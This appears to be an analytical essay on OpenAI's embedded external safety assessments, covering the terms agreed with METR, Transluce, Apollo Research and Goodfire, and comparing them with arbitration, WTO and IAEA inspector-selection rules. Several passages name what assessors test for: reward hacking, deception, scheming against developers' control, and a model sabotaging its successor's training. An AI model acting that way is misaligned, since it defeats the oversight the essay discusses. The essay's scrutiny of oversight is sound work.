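The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR as one of the four assessors and sets out common protocols. These cover how the two sides set and revise the scope, the secure site where assessors work, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Security researchers commonly accept such delays so that a software maker can fix a flaw before criminals learn about it.

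The cooling-off periods deal with the problem that assessors may have to judge a former colleague's work. Balesni helped found Apollo Research in 2023, then moved to OpenAI and worked on tests of whether models behave as intended. Apollo is now assessing that kind of work at OpenAI, and might have been assessing Balesni's if he had not left.

METR has the most freedom of the four assessors. Its first assessment will look for misaligned behaviour, or behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and the training process rewards some of the results. METR may sample saved copies of the model from different stages of the run, records of what the model did, and monitoring logs. Within those limits, METR decides what to look for, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have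 missed. OpenAI defined the run by its size, so it is hard to suspect the company of picking one that would make it look good. A second assessment would test the monitoring systems themselves, but OpenAI describes that agreement as preliminary.

### Transluce's terms

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its conditions in unusual detail three days before OpenAI's announcement. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit beginning in early December. Transluce staff will examine the tests OpenAI runs late in a model's development to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward through a trick instead of doing the task.

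Six weeks is a short time, and the period includes Christmas. It may be enough to judge whether a set of tests is any good, because the tests already exist and Transluce can read the transcripts of earlier runs. It would not be enough to follow a model through its training. Both sides intend a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Transluce will work with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It can use some of its own tools and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how that affected its conclusions, so a company that turns down a reasonable request can expect readers to hear about it. METR disclosed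 the check that Anthropic cancelled, but Transluce's disclosure is planned from the start.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers their computing costs and lends them devices and desks. Donors therefore must fund the assessment of a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and few nonprofits could afford many visits on those terms.

OpenAI must approve each member of the team before work starts. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are fair grounds for refusing someone who will read a company's secrets. But publishing these grounds does little to prevent unfair refusals if OpenAI itself judges whether they apply. Its lawyers might see a researcher who has criticised the company harshly as a confidentiality risk. Transluce has promised to report when it is refused access, and it would help if it also reported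 when team members are refused, or at least how many.

OpenAI sees Transluce's report before release and may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so that phrase covers nearly the whole report. Transluce keeps editorial control and may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It has less protection than METR has under Anthropic's October terms, which list narrow categories for redaction in advance.

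The other restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most damaging clause in the agreement, because much of the danger that worries evaluators arises before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also cause harm inside the company, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Transluce can look for such problems in at least one internal model, but it cannot publish what it finds.

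Transluce can report concerns to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings and also hears appeals. Transluce takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI first, then to executives and the committee, but it may also raise concerns with the committee directly. This is better than an arrangement in which an evaluator can complain only to the managers it is evaluating, because an executive who wants a passage removed knows that directors will read it anyway. But the committee is part of OpenAI's structure, and critics who distrust the company had no part in choosing it. The terms that Transluce published also don't oblige OpenAI to act on any finding.

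Transluce's report will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside assessments, covering the assessor's independence, access and disclosures. It is meant to let readers tell whether a developer could have steered an assessment. Transluce can support its claim to independence by noting that it takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and controls the text, but it will also have to explain OpenAI's approval of the team and the ban on publishing results about internal models. The standard is voluntary and was written by evaluators, so developers may regard it as one side's opening position in a negotiation. Even so, it makes the terms of different assessments easier to compare than when every contract uses its own vocabulary.

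### Apollo's rules on talking to staff

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo will publish two reports.

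Apollo has more people and more time than Transluce, and its redaction clause is a little better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". It may describe how a redaction weakens a conclusion and list questions it could not assess.

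Its rules on employees are stricter than one might expect for an embedded team. Apollo cannot publish information that rests on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Some such rule makes sense, because employees misremember things or know only their own part of the work. METR has already found Anthropic's staff misunderstanding one another about a training method. A formal statement also commits the company, which could not later dismiss it as one engineer's opinion. But OpenAI has least reason to attest to the most embarrassing facts. If it declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers will know that something is missing but not what it is.

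Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The dismissed researchers had asked OpenAI to spell out how staff could work with outside groups, and this rule does so. It also means that an unapproved engineer cannot bring Apollo bad news about a model without OpenAI knowing. That engineer would do better to go to the Safety and Security Committee, because California protects complaints made inside a company.

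Apollo has worked closely with OpenAI before, publishing joint research on training models not to scheme and on how models behave when they know someone is testing them. That experience should help the team find problems faster. But Apollo will also be judging some methods it helped to study, and it would be awkward to discover now that the earlier work had missed something important.

### Goodfire's different job

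The company Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will embed researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to monitor training runs and find faults in them. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Helping a client fix a problem is useful, possibly more useful than writing a report, but outsiders have no particular reason to believe a consultant who says the problem is gone. The commercial ties are also complicated. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that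 much money suggests some independence. But Anthropic bought a small stake in Goodfire in 2025, so OpenAI's chief rival has invested in one of its assessors.

### How far this falls short of Altman's pledge

Two of the assessors were open about the gap between their access and an employee's. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful testing needs access equivalent to an employee's. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) then warned that embedded evaluation programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. Seven weeks after its September statement, Apollo announced a pilot with "scoped rules of access".

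Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews were important because employees tell investigators what the investigators have overlooked. Korbak distinguished an auditor with an employee's access from one "hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

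Mowshowitz was kinder. He thought OpenAI had voluntarily chosen four good organisations for valuable investigations, but he said the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible, but did not mention the stronger promise of 12 September.

Ahmad replied to critics that OpenAI was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use, in the areas that mattered most for checking safety claims. The company told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that it had a process for confirming anything they learned informally. It also said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

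The point about standards is partly fair, since AEF-1 sets a minimum for outside assessments in general, and Apollo's principles are only a proposal. But there were no standards when Altman made his promise either, and a company does not need one to let an assessor read Slack. A better defence would be that narrow questions get clearer answers. If Apollo reports that training did or did not reward subversion, readers will know what it set out to test and can ask whether the evidence was good enough. Six people free to read everything might spend four months just getting familiar with the material.

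But dividing the work four ways means that no assessor sees the whole company. Each also has less bargaining power than a single evaluator would, because OpenAI could lose any one of them and still say it has independent assessors. Transluce will be the first to find out whether it can get better terms, when it negotiates its return in early 2027.

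## How arbitration panels are chosen

Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own evaluators, and nobody who distrusts the companies had a vote. In arbitration, by contrast, both sides of a dispute help choose the private judges whose ruling they agree to accept in place of a court's. Companies and governments have used arbitration for so long that their rules address most of the ways one side can sabotage the selection of judges.

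Two sets of rules cover many of the largest international cases. The first is used by the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, which handles claims that foreign investors bring against governments. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote the second, which parties can use with almost any institution, or with none. Under both, a tribunal usually has three members. Each side names one, which is called party appointment, and the third chairs the tribunal.

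### Forming a tribunal

Under the ICSID (2023) rules, the sides have 45 days after a case is registered to agree on the number of arbitrators, which must be odd, and how to choose them. If they don't agree, each side appoints one arbitrator and the two sides jointly choose the tribunal's president. Neither side may appoint a citizen of the state in the dispute or of the investor's home state unless the other side consents, which rules out the most obvious partisans.

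A government that expects to lose could try to block the case by never appointing an arbitrator. After 90 days, either side can ask ICSID's Chair, who is the president of the World Bank, to fill the empty seats. The Chair consults both sides as far as possible, tries to act within 30 days, and picks from a standing list of people put forward by member states and the Chair. This makes the Chair an appointing authority, a third party that fills a seat when the two sides cannot agree, so a side that refuses to take part loses only its own choice of arbitrator.

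Under the UNCITRAL rules, each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose the chair. According to ICSID's *Number of Arbitrators and Method of Appointment*, once one side has named its arbitrator, the other has 30 days to name its own before the appointing authority can step in, and the two arbitrators then have 30 days to agree on a chair. If the appointing authority fails to act, the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), an intergovernmental body in The Hague, can designate a replacement, according to the PCA's *UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules* page.

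When several parties share a side, the UNCITRAL rules expect them to appoint one arbitrator jointly. If they can't, the appointing authority may choose the whole tribunal and revoke the other side's appointment. Letting that appointment stand would be worse, though revoking it seems hard on a party that followed the rules, because the parties would not have an equal say. France's highest civil court annulled the award in the Dutco case for this reason in 1992. One company had appointed its own arbitrator, while its two opponents, one of them Siemens, had to share one under protest.

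This rule is probably the most important one for AI, because the critics have no single representative. A developer could name its arbitrator quickly while the critics were still arguing about theirs. Under the UNCITRAL rules, the appointing authority would then probably choose all the arbitrators.

### Disclosure, challenge and removal

An ICSID appointee has 20 days to accept the appointment and sign a declaration about their independence, impartiality and availability, and must report any later change. Each side must also name any outsider funding its case and, if the funder is an organisation, whoever owns and controls it. The arbitrators see those names so they can check for their own ties to them. A similar rule for AI evaluators would shorten arguments like the one over whose money reached METR through RAND.

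Either side may challenge an arbitrator by formally requesting their removal for bias or a conflict of interest. It must do so within 21 days of the tribunal's formation, or of the day it learned or should have learned the relevant facts. The other side replies, the arbitrator may comment on the facts, and the case pauses unless both sides want to continue.

When a party challenges an arbitrator, the two remaining arbitrators normally decide the challenge. Wolters Kluwer's *Some Highlights of the Amended ICSID Arbitration Rules* calls this a "much-criticized feature". The criticism is understandable, since the two are judging a colleague whom they may meet again on another tribunal, perhaps with the roles reversed. ICSID's amended rules let them avoid this. If they cannot decide "for any reason", the challenge goes to the Chair, who also decides when a challenge covers most of the tribunal.

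Under the UNCITRAL rules, a contested challenge goes straight to the appointing authority. The test is also easier to meet, because a challenger only has to show justifiable doubts about an arbitrator's impartiality or independence, whereas ICSID requires a "manifest" lack of the qualities an arbitrator needs. The UNCITRAL rules would suit AI safety disputes better, since any two evaluators asked to judge a third would probably know that person.

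A party to an ICSID arbitration may replace its own appointee only until the tribunal is complete. If its arbitrator later resigns without the consent of the other two, the Chair fills the seat, so the party can't get a new pick by persuading its arbitrator to quit. Anthropic, by contrast, can end METR's access whenever it likes.

The parties pay ICSID, which then pays the arbitrators at its own rates, so arbitrators don't bill the side that appointed them. ICSID needs both sides' consent to publish an award, but it treats 60 days of silence as consent. If a side objects, ICSID can still publish extracts of the legal reasoning.

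### Strike and rank

Party appointment doesn't work for a single arbitrator, or for a chair the sides cannot agree on, so arbitration bodies often use strike and rank instead. In the UNCITRAL version, the appointing authority sends both sides the same list of at least three names. Each side has 15 days to delete the people it objects to and number the rest in order of preference, and it doesn't have to show the other side its choices. The authority appoints the candidate with the best combined ranking. If no name is left, the authority chooses freely.

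Unlike a challenge, a strike needs no reason, so a party can use it to act on a suspicion it can't prove, such as that a candidate is too friendly with the other side. Many institutions limit the number of strikes so that one party can't reject everyone. With five candidates and two strikes each, at least one candidate always remains.

The table shows three disputes over the same five candidates. In each, both sides honestly strike their last two choices.

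| Side 1 prefers | Side 2 prefers | Side 1 strikes | Side 2 strikes | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | e, d, c, b, a | d, e | b, a | c |
| a, b, c, d, e | e, b, d, c, a | d, e | c, a | b |
| a, b, c, d, e | c, b, a, d, e | d, e | d, e | a, b, c |

In the first dispute, the two sides rank the candidates in opposite orders, and the rule selects c, the middle choice of both. In the second, both sides rank b second, and the rule selects b. The rule works best in cases like the second, where the sides find a candidate they both like without having to reveal their preferences to each other.

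The third dispute is less hostile but causes more trouble. Both sides want to avoid d and e, so both use their strikes on them. The other three candidates then tie, because each one's two rankings add up to four.

Side 1 can do better by being dishonest. If it expects side 2 to strike d and e anyway, it can strike b and c, which leaves only a, its favourite. Side 2 can reason the same way and strike a and b to get c. If both try this, they strike a, b and c between them, and the job goes to d, whom both ranked fourth out of five.

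De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight studied this weakness in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014). They call the procedure veto-rank and trace its problems to both sides moving at once, so each has to guess what the other will do. They propose a shortlist rule instead, in which the sides take turns. With five candidates, one side picks three and the other chooses one of them.

The shortlist rule selects c in the first dispute and b in the second, whichever side draws up the list. In the third, side 1 would list a, d and e, knowing that side 2 would choose a. If side 2 went first, it would list c, d and e, and get c. Going first is an advantage, but a coin toss can fairly decide who does. Neither side can end up with d through a failed bluff. Each side can also guarantee itself its middle choice or better. The side that draws up the list can name its own top three, and the side that chooses will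 find at least one of its top three among any three of the five names.

De Clippel and colleagues tested both procedures in laboratory experiments. The results fitted the theory, and shortlisting performed better. The theory assumes each side knows what the other wants, which is reasonable for a union and an employer who have bargained for years, but less so for a developer facing critics it has never met.

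Neither procedure can improve the original list. If all five candidates came from one consulting firm, the parties would get a consultant from that firm however they struck and ranked the names. Whoever writes the list therefore has a good deal of power, which people tend to overlook because the parties seem to be making the choice.

### The evidence on bias

Party-appointed arbitrators may favour the side that appointed them. Albert Jan van den Berg, a Dutch arbitrator, looked for signs of this in *Dissenting Opinions by Party-Appointed Arbitrators in Investment Arbitration* (2011). He reviewed about 150 investment cases and found dissenting opinions in 34. In nearly all of those, the losing side had appointed the dissenter.

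If appointments were unrelated to votes, the winning side's appointee should have dissented about as often as the losing side's. The count is therefore strong evidence that the two are connected, but it doesn't show how. An arbitrator might lean towards a party out of gratitude or in the hope of another appointment. Or the party's lawyers might have read the arbitrator's past opinions and hired someone who already agreed with them, in which case the dissent would be sincere.

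An experiment can separate these explanations by assigning the appointment at random. In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017), Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev gave arbitration professionals an imaginary case and asked how they would divide the legal costs, a matter on which arbitrators have a lot of freedom. Everyone read about the same dispute, but Puig and Strezhnev randomly varied which side had supposedly made the appointment. The professionals tended to favour the side they were told had appointed them.

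No lawyer had selected these people for their views, and no future fees depended on their answers, so the bias came from the appointment itself. The effect might be smaller in real arbitration, because these people were only dividing costs in a made-up case, while real arbitrators may decide billion-dollar awards and have colleagues to persuade and a reputation to protect. But real arbitrators also have clients, which could make the effect larger. One remedy would be to keep arbitrators from knowing who appointed them. That could work for a panel reading documents, but it is unlikely to work for an evaluator based in the company's office.

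Strikes have a different weakness when one side knows the candidates much better than the other. Americans in a dispute with their stockbrokers usually have to go to arbitration under the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. A computer generates a random list of arbitrators, then the customer and the firm each strike some names and rank the rest. A customer may do this once in their life, while a large brokerage is a repeat player, a party that appears before the same arbitrators often and so learns which of them favour it.

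Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined roughly 9,000 of these cases in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018). They found that some arbitrators consistently favoured the industry and others the customers. The lists were random, so neither group should have been more likely to appear on them, but the industry-friendly arbitrators were 40% more likely to be selected.

This happens even under rules that treat both sides alike. Suppose each side can strike four names from a list of ten. The firm strikes the four arbitrators most generous to customers. The customer, who has heard of none of the ten, strikes four more or less at random. Whoever is left comes from the six that the firm prefers.

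Egan, Matvos and Seru argue that the damage extends to the whole pool of arbitrators. Because arbitrators want work, they have a reason to be kinder to firms if firms choose with more knowledge than customers do. Their model suggests that customers would do better if both sides had less say in the selection, contrary to the usual assumption that more choice must help the weaker party.

A large AI developer would be the repeat player with almost any list of evaluators. It would have worked with most of the candidates and might know which of them accept vague answers. Some critics know the field just as well, but a parents' group or a trade union would be in much the same position as the stockbroker's customer. Publishing every arbiter's past decisions would narrow the gap, although these groups would still need someone to read them.

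### The defence of party appointment

Jan Paulsson, a prominent arbitrator, argued in his lecture *Moral Hazard in International Dispute Resolution* (2010) that instead of each side appointing its own arbitrator, the sides should choose all three jointly or let a neutral institution choose them. Charles Brower and Charles Rosenberg replied to Paulsson and van den Berg in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale* (2013). Brower had seen party appointment under unusual strain as an American member of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal.

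Brower and Rosenberg think the dissents prove less than van den Berg supposes. If 34 of 150 cases had a dissent, then in the other 116 the losing side's own appointee went along with the result. Some of these were partial victories for both sides, so the figure slightly overstates the arbitrators' independence. Still, appointees who always voted for the side that chose them would have dissented far more often.

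Their stronger argument is that appointing an arbitrator gives each side confidence in the panel. A government that has picked one of the three arbitrators knows that at least one of them will understand its legal system and make sure the others consider its argument. It will also have more trouble dismissing a defeat as a conspiracy, particularly if its own appointee signed the award. Users of arbitration seem to agree. In a 2012 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case, 76% of respondents preferred each side to appoint one of the three arbitrators.

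Most of those respondents were arbitration lawyers who enjoy choosing arbitrators, so the number needs some discounting. But Paulsson's alternative also depends on finding an institution that everyone trusts, which was the original problem. At ICSID, the president of the World Bank has the final say and has almost always been an American, which is a concern for developing countries that face claims from American investors.

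Party appointment accepts some bias and tries to balance it. The two partisan arbitrators may cancel each other out, which leaves the decision to the chair. The chair is then effectively a sole arbitrator who hears from two well-informed advocates, so the method of choosing the chair matters most. This could work quite well for judging, for example, whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. It would be a poor way to choose people to measure how often a model breaks into computers, because a number negotiated by two partisans is less useful than one measured by a competent tester.

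### Iran and the United States

An arbitration system that can survive the relationship between Iran and the United States could probably handle disputes between Anthropic and its critics. In January 1981 the two governments, which had broken off diplomatic relations, made a deal through Algeria. Iran released 52 American hostages, and a new tribunal in The Hague would settle the financial claims left by the revolution.

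The tribunal has nine members. Each government appoints three, and those six choose the other three, who come from other countries. If the six cannot agree, an appointing authority chooses them. The head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration appointed Charles Moons, the president of the Dutch Supreme Court, to this role. The governments share the costs equally and adopted the UNCITRAL rules with some changes.

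Moons soon had to rule on a challenge to a neutral member. At the start of 1982, Iran announced that it no longer accepted Nils Mangård, a Swedish judge and one of the three neutral members. Iran thought its loss of confidence was enough to remove him. Moons rejected the objection in March 1982, and Mangård stayed. If Moons had accepted it, either government could have dismissed neutral members it disliked until none were left.

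In September 1984 two of the Iranian arbitrators physically attacked Mangård at the tribunal. Hearings stopped, and the United States asked Moons to disqualify both men. Iran replaced them before Moons ruled, and the tribunal went back to work. The rules already covered a breakdown this serious. Moons, who was outside the tribunal, had the power to decide, and both governments knew what would happen if they did nothing.

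The tribunal also adapted its rules to stop resignations from disrupting cases. An arbitrator who resigned after hearing a case on the merits still had to finish it. This became known as the Mosk rule, after the American member Richard Mosk.

The tribunal says it has closed more than 3,900 cases. Well over 2,000 of those were small claims that the governments settled with a single payment in 1990, so the tribunal judged far fewer cases than the total suggests. But it did decide hundreds of bitter commercial disputes, and Americans collected more than $2 billion. Four decades after its founding, it was still working through large claims between the two governments.

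Money helped keep the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal working as much as procedure did. The deal that created it put $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets into an account to pay successful American claimants, and Iran promised to replenish it whenever it fell below $500 million. Winners could therefore collect without Iran's cooperation. Iran also had large claims of its own, which it would have jeopardised by withdrawing. An AI developer that has promised to cooperate with an arbiter has usually set aside nothing that it would lose by breaking that promise.

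### The WTO Appellate Body

Many lawyers considered the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) the most successful international court in the world, but a single WTO member stopped it by blocking all new appointments. When one country accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of three hears the case first. The loser could then appeal to the Appellate Body, where three of the seven members heard each appeal. Members served four-year terms, renewable once.

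The WTO's members appoint the Appellate Body by consensus, so any government present can block a candidate by objecting. This mostly worked for two decades, but in 2016 the Obama administration refused to support a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, because it objected to rulings he had taken part in. The Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017 onwards.

The United States complained that the Appellate Body invented obligations that no country had agreed to, treated its own rulings as binding precedent, and ignored its 90-day deadline. It also objected to members who continued working on cases after their terms ended. Other governments partly shared these complaints. The arguments are serious, but the veto let one government press them without having to persuade any other.

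The WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning without being abolished, because its members' terms ran out and no one replaced them. On 11 December 2019 only one member was left, two short of the number needed to hear an appeal. That member's term ended in November 2020, and the seats have been empty since. More than 80 times, the United States has blocked a proposal to start filling them, though some 130 governments support it.

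A panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a country that loses can block the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a court with no judges. Lawyers call this "appealing into the void", and governments have done it about 30 times.

The WTO's first-stage panels still work because their members can be appointed without both countries' agreement. If the two countries cannot agree on panel members within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to appoint them. No one had equivalent power to appoint members of the WTO's appeals body.

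Giving the WTO's director-general the same power over the Appellate Body would have kept its seats full, but the United States might then have ignored the rulings or left. A powerful party will sometimes join only if it can veto appointments. A better compromise might be a veto that expires, so that a party can reject several candidates but cannot leave a seat empty forever.

In 2020 the European Union, China and others set up a substitute for the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Under it, they take appeals to arbitrators from a pool of ten. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025. The arrangement binds only its members, and the United States has not joined.

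### The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed

AI has its own example of an agreed panel, although it was meant to settle a commercial question. For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, depended on when OpenAI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the attempts to define it more precisely. In 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems capable of producing about $100 billion in profits.

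OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and that decision could end or change Microsoft's rights. Nolan (2025) reports in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one impressive model. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

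OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or the end of 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

Conditions were almost ideal for party appointment because there were two sides, both with good lawyers and clear interests. OpenAI would save money if the panel confirmed that it had built AGI, while Microsoft would keep its revenue share if the panel did not. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, though, so it might have welcomed owning part of the first company to build AGI. Each could have named one expert and left the choice of a chair to an appointing authority.

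The companies do not appear to have published any such rule. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticised them for not revealing who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition of AGI. The contract may have contained a selection method that outsiders never saw. If it didn't, the companies only postponed their argument, because people who disagree about what AGI is will also disagree about who is qualified to recognise it.

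The panel's remit was also one-sided, because the panel could verify a declaration of AGI but only OpenAI could make one. This protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, which was what it feared. It would not have helped anyone who thought OpenAI had already built AGI without declaring it. The public, which might care a great deal about that question, was not a party to the contract.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (Microsoft, 2026). They rewrote their deal two months later, and the April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and runs through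 2032.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause was gone, and Willison drew the same conclusion from the new wording. Neither company has explained what happened to the panel, but it no longer has an obvious purpose. It lasted six months, and there is no public sign that anyone was ever appointed to it.

The rewrite was probably good business, because lawyers can apply a 2030 date without asking an expert. A fixed date seldom works for safety questions, because it doesn't show whether a model is fit to release.

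## How nuclear inspectors are appointed and refused

A government that agrees to nuclear inspections doesn't choose its inspectors, but it can refuse individual ones. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. Their main job is to check that governments are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. They count fuel rods and sample uranium to check a country's records against what is in its plants, and they service the cameras and seals that the agency leaves there between visits.

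The IAEA's director general hires the inspectors as international civil servants. Under the agency's statute, the director general should put competence and integrity first, and then recruit from as many countries as possible. Inspectors may not take instructions from any government, including their own. Member states fund them through compulsory contributions, and the United States pays about a quarter of the total. An inspector's salary therefore doesn't depend on the country under inspection, although a large contributor that pays late can leave the whole agency short of money.

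### Designation

Before inspectors can work in a country, the International Atomic Energy Agency must get the country's government to approve each of them by name. This procedure is called designation. The usual rules come from INFCIRC/153, the model for the agreements that countries without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The director general first writes to the government with the candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The government has 30 days to say whether it accepts. The director general may designate only people the government has accepted, so silence does not count as consent. The government should then issue any visa as quickly as possible. It can later ask the director general to withdraw an inspector's designation without giving a reason, and he must do so immediately.

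When a government objects to someone, the agency proposes someone else. Paragraph 9 of the model agreement lets the director general refer repeated refusals that "would impede the inspections" to the Board of Governors, the 35 governments that oversee the agency, for "appropriate action". The paragraph doesn't define how many refusals are too many or what the action might be. Under other parts of the agreement, the Board can call on a state to take urgent steps, and it can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency can't verify that nuclear material is still in peaceful use. But most of the Board's member governments would like to keep their own right to refuse inspectors.

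A dispute about what the agreement means can also go to arbitration. The two sides form a panel much as they would under the UNCITRAL rules, with the president of the International Court of Justice as the appointing authority. The Board's findings on whether material has been diverted cannot go to arbitration.

Under the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model text that gives inspectors wider access, an inspector's designation now takes effect unless the government rejects it within three months. That period begins once the Board has approved the official and the director general has notified the government. The government must also issue a visa within a month of a request, and the visa must be valid for at least a year and for repeated visits. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, includes the protocol's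 text.

This change is useful because a ministry can no longer quietly slow down inspections by leaving a letter unanswered. It has to refuse in writing and take responsibility for the refusal. But a government willing to refuse openly can still reject anyone within the three months, or have a designation withdrawn years later.

The agency also can't freely publish what its inspectors find. INFCIRC/153 restricts details to the Board and to staff who need them, and requires the consent of the states concerned to publish even a summary. But journalists often see the reports on Iran within hours, and the Board has released several of them within about a week.

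### Why governments can refuse

The IAEA's statute requires it only to consult a government before designating an inspector. The stronger right to refuse an inspector developed through rules that the Board wrote a few years after the agency's founding. In 1960 the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectors* set out how the director general should notify a government of a proposed inspector, but the Board put off every proposal about where inspectors should come from. The following year, the IAEA explained that the rules would bind a country only once they were part of its own agreement. Governments could therefore bargain over them.

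Governments worried mainly about spying, because inspectors visit plants that commercial rivals and hostile armies would like to see. In the negotiations over INFCIRC/153 in 1970 and 1971, West Germany and Japan, which were building up nuclear industries, were especially anxious about trade secrets. The paragraph that lets a government object to an inspector also requires the IAEA to protect industrial secrets. Nationality matters too, since few governments would welcome an inspector from a country they might soon be at war with.

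The right to refuse inspectors probably persuaded some countries to accept inspections at all, and it usually does little harm because the agency sends another inspector with similar training. It does more harm when the refused inspector is hard to replace. Uranium enrichment plants, for example, spin uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges to increase the share of the type of uranium that reactors and bombs use. A newcomer can read the meters and count the cylinders at such a plant, but someone who has visited it for ten years is more likely to notice that the piping has changed and to know why that matters.

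A government can therefore remove the most knowledgeable inspectors while allowing as many inspections as before. Paragraph 9 is a weak defence against this because it applies when refusals impede inspections, and less experienced inspectors still carry out inspections.

### Iran's withdrawals of designation

Iran had removed inspectors before. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions, it barred 38 of them, and the IAEA said it still had enough inspectors for its work there. In 2010 Iran barred two more, whom it accused of making a false report about equipment missing from a laboratory, but the agency stood by them.

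The withdrawals of September 2023 were smaller than those of 2007 but did more damage. Rafael Grossi (2023), the agency's director general, announced in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that Iran had removed "about one third of the core group" of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He said these inspectors had unique knowledge of enrichment technology. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted the move but condemned it as "disproportionate and unprecedented". Given the 2007 withdrawals, "unprecedented" is doubtful as a description of the numbers, though it may be fair for the loss of expertise.

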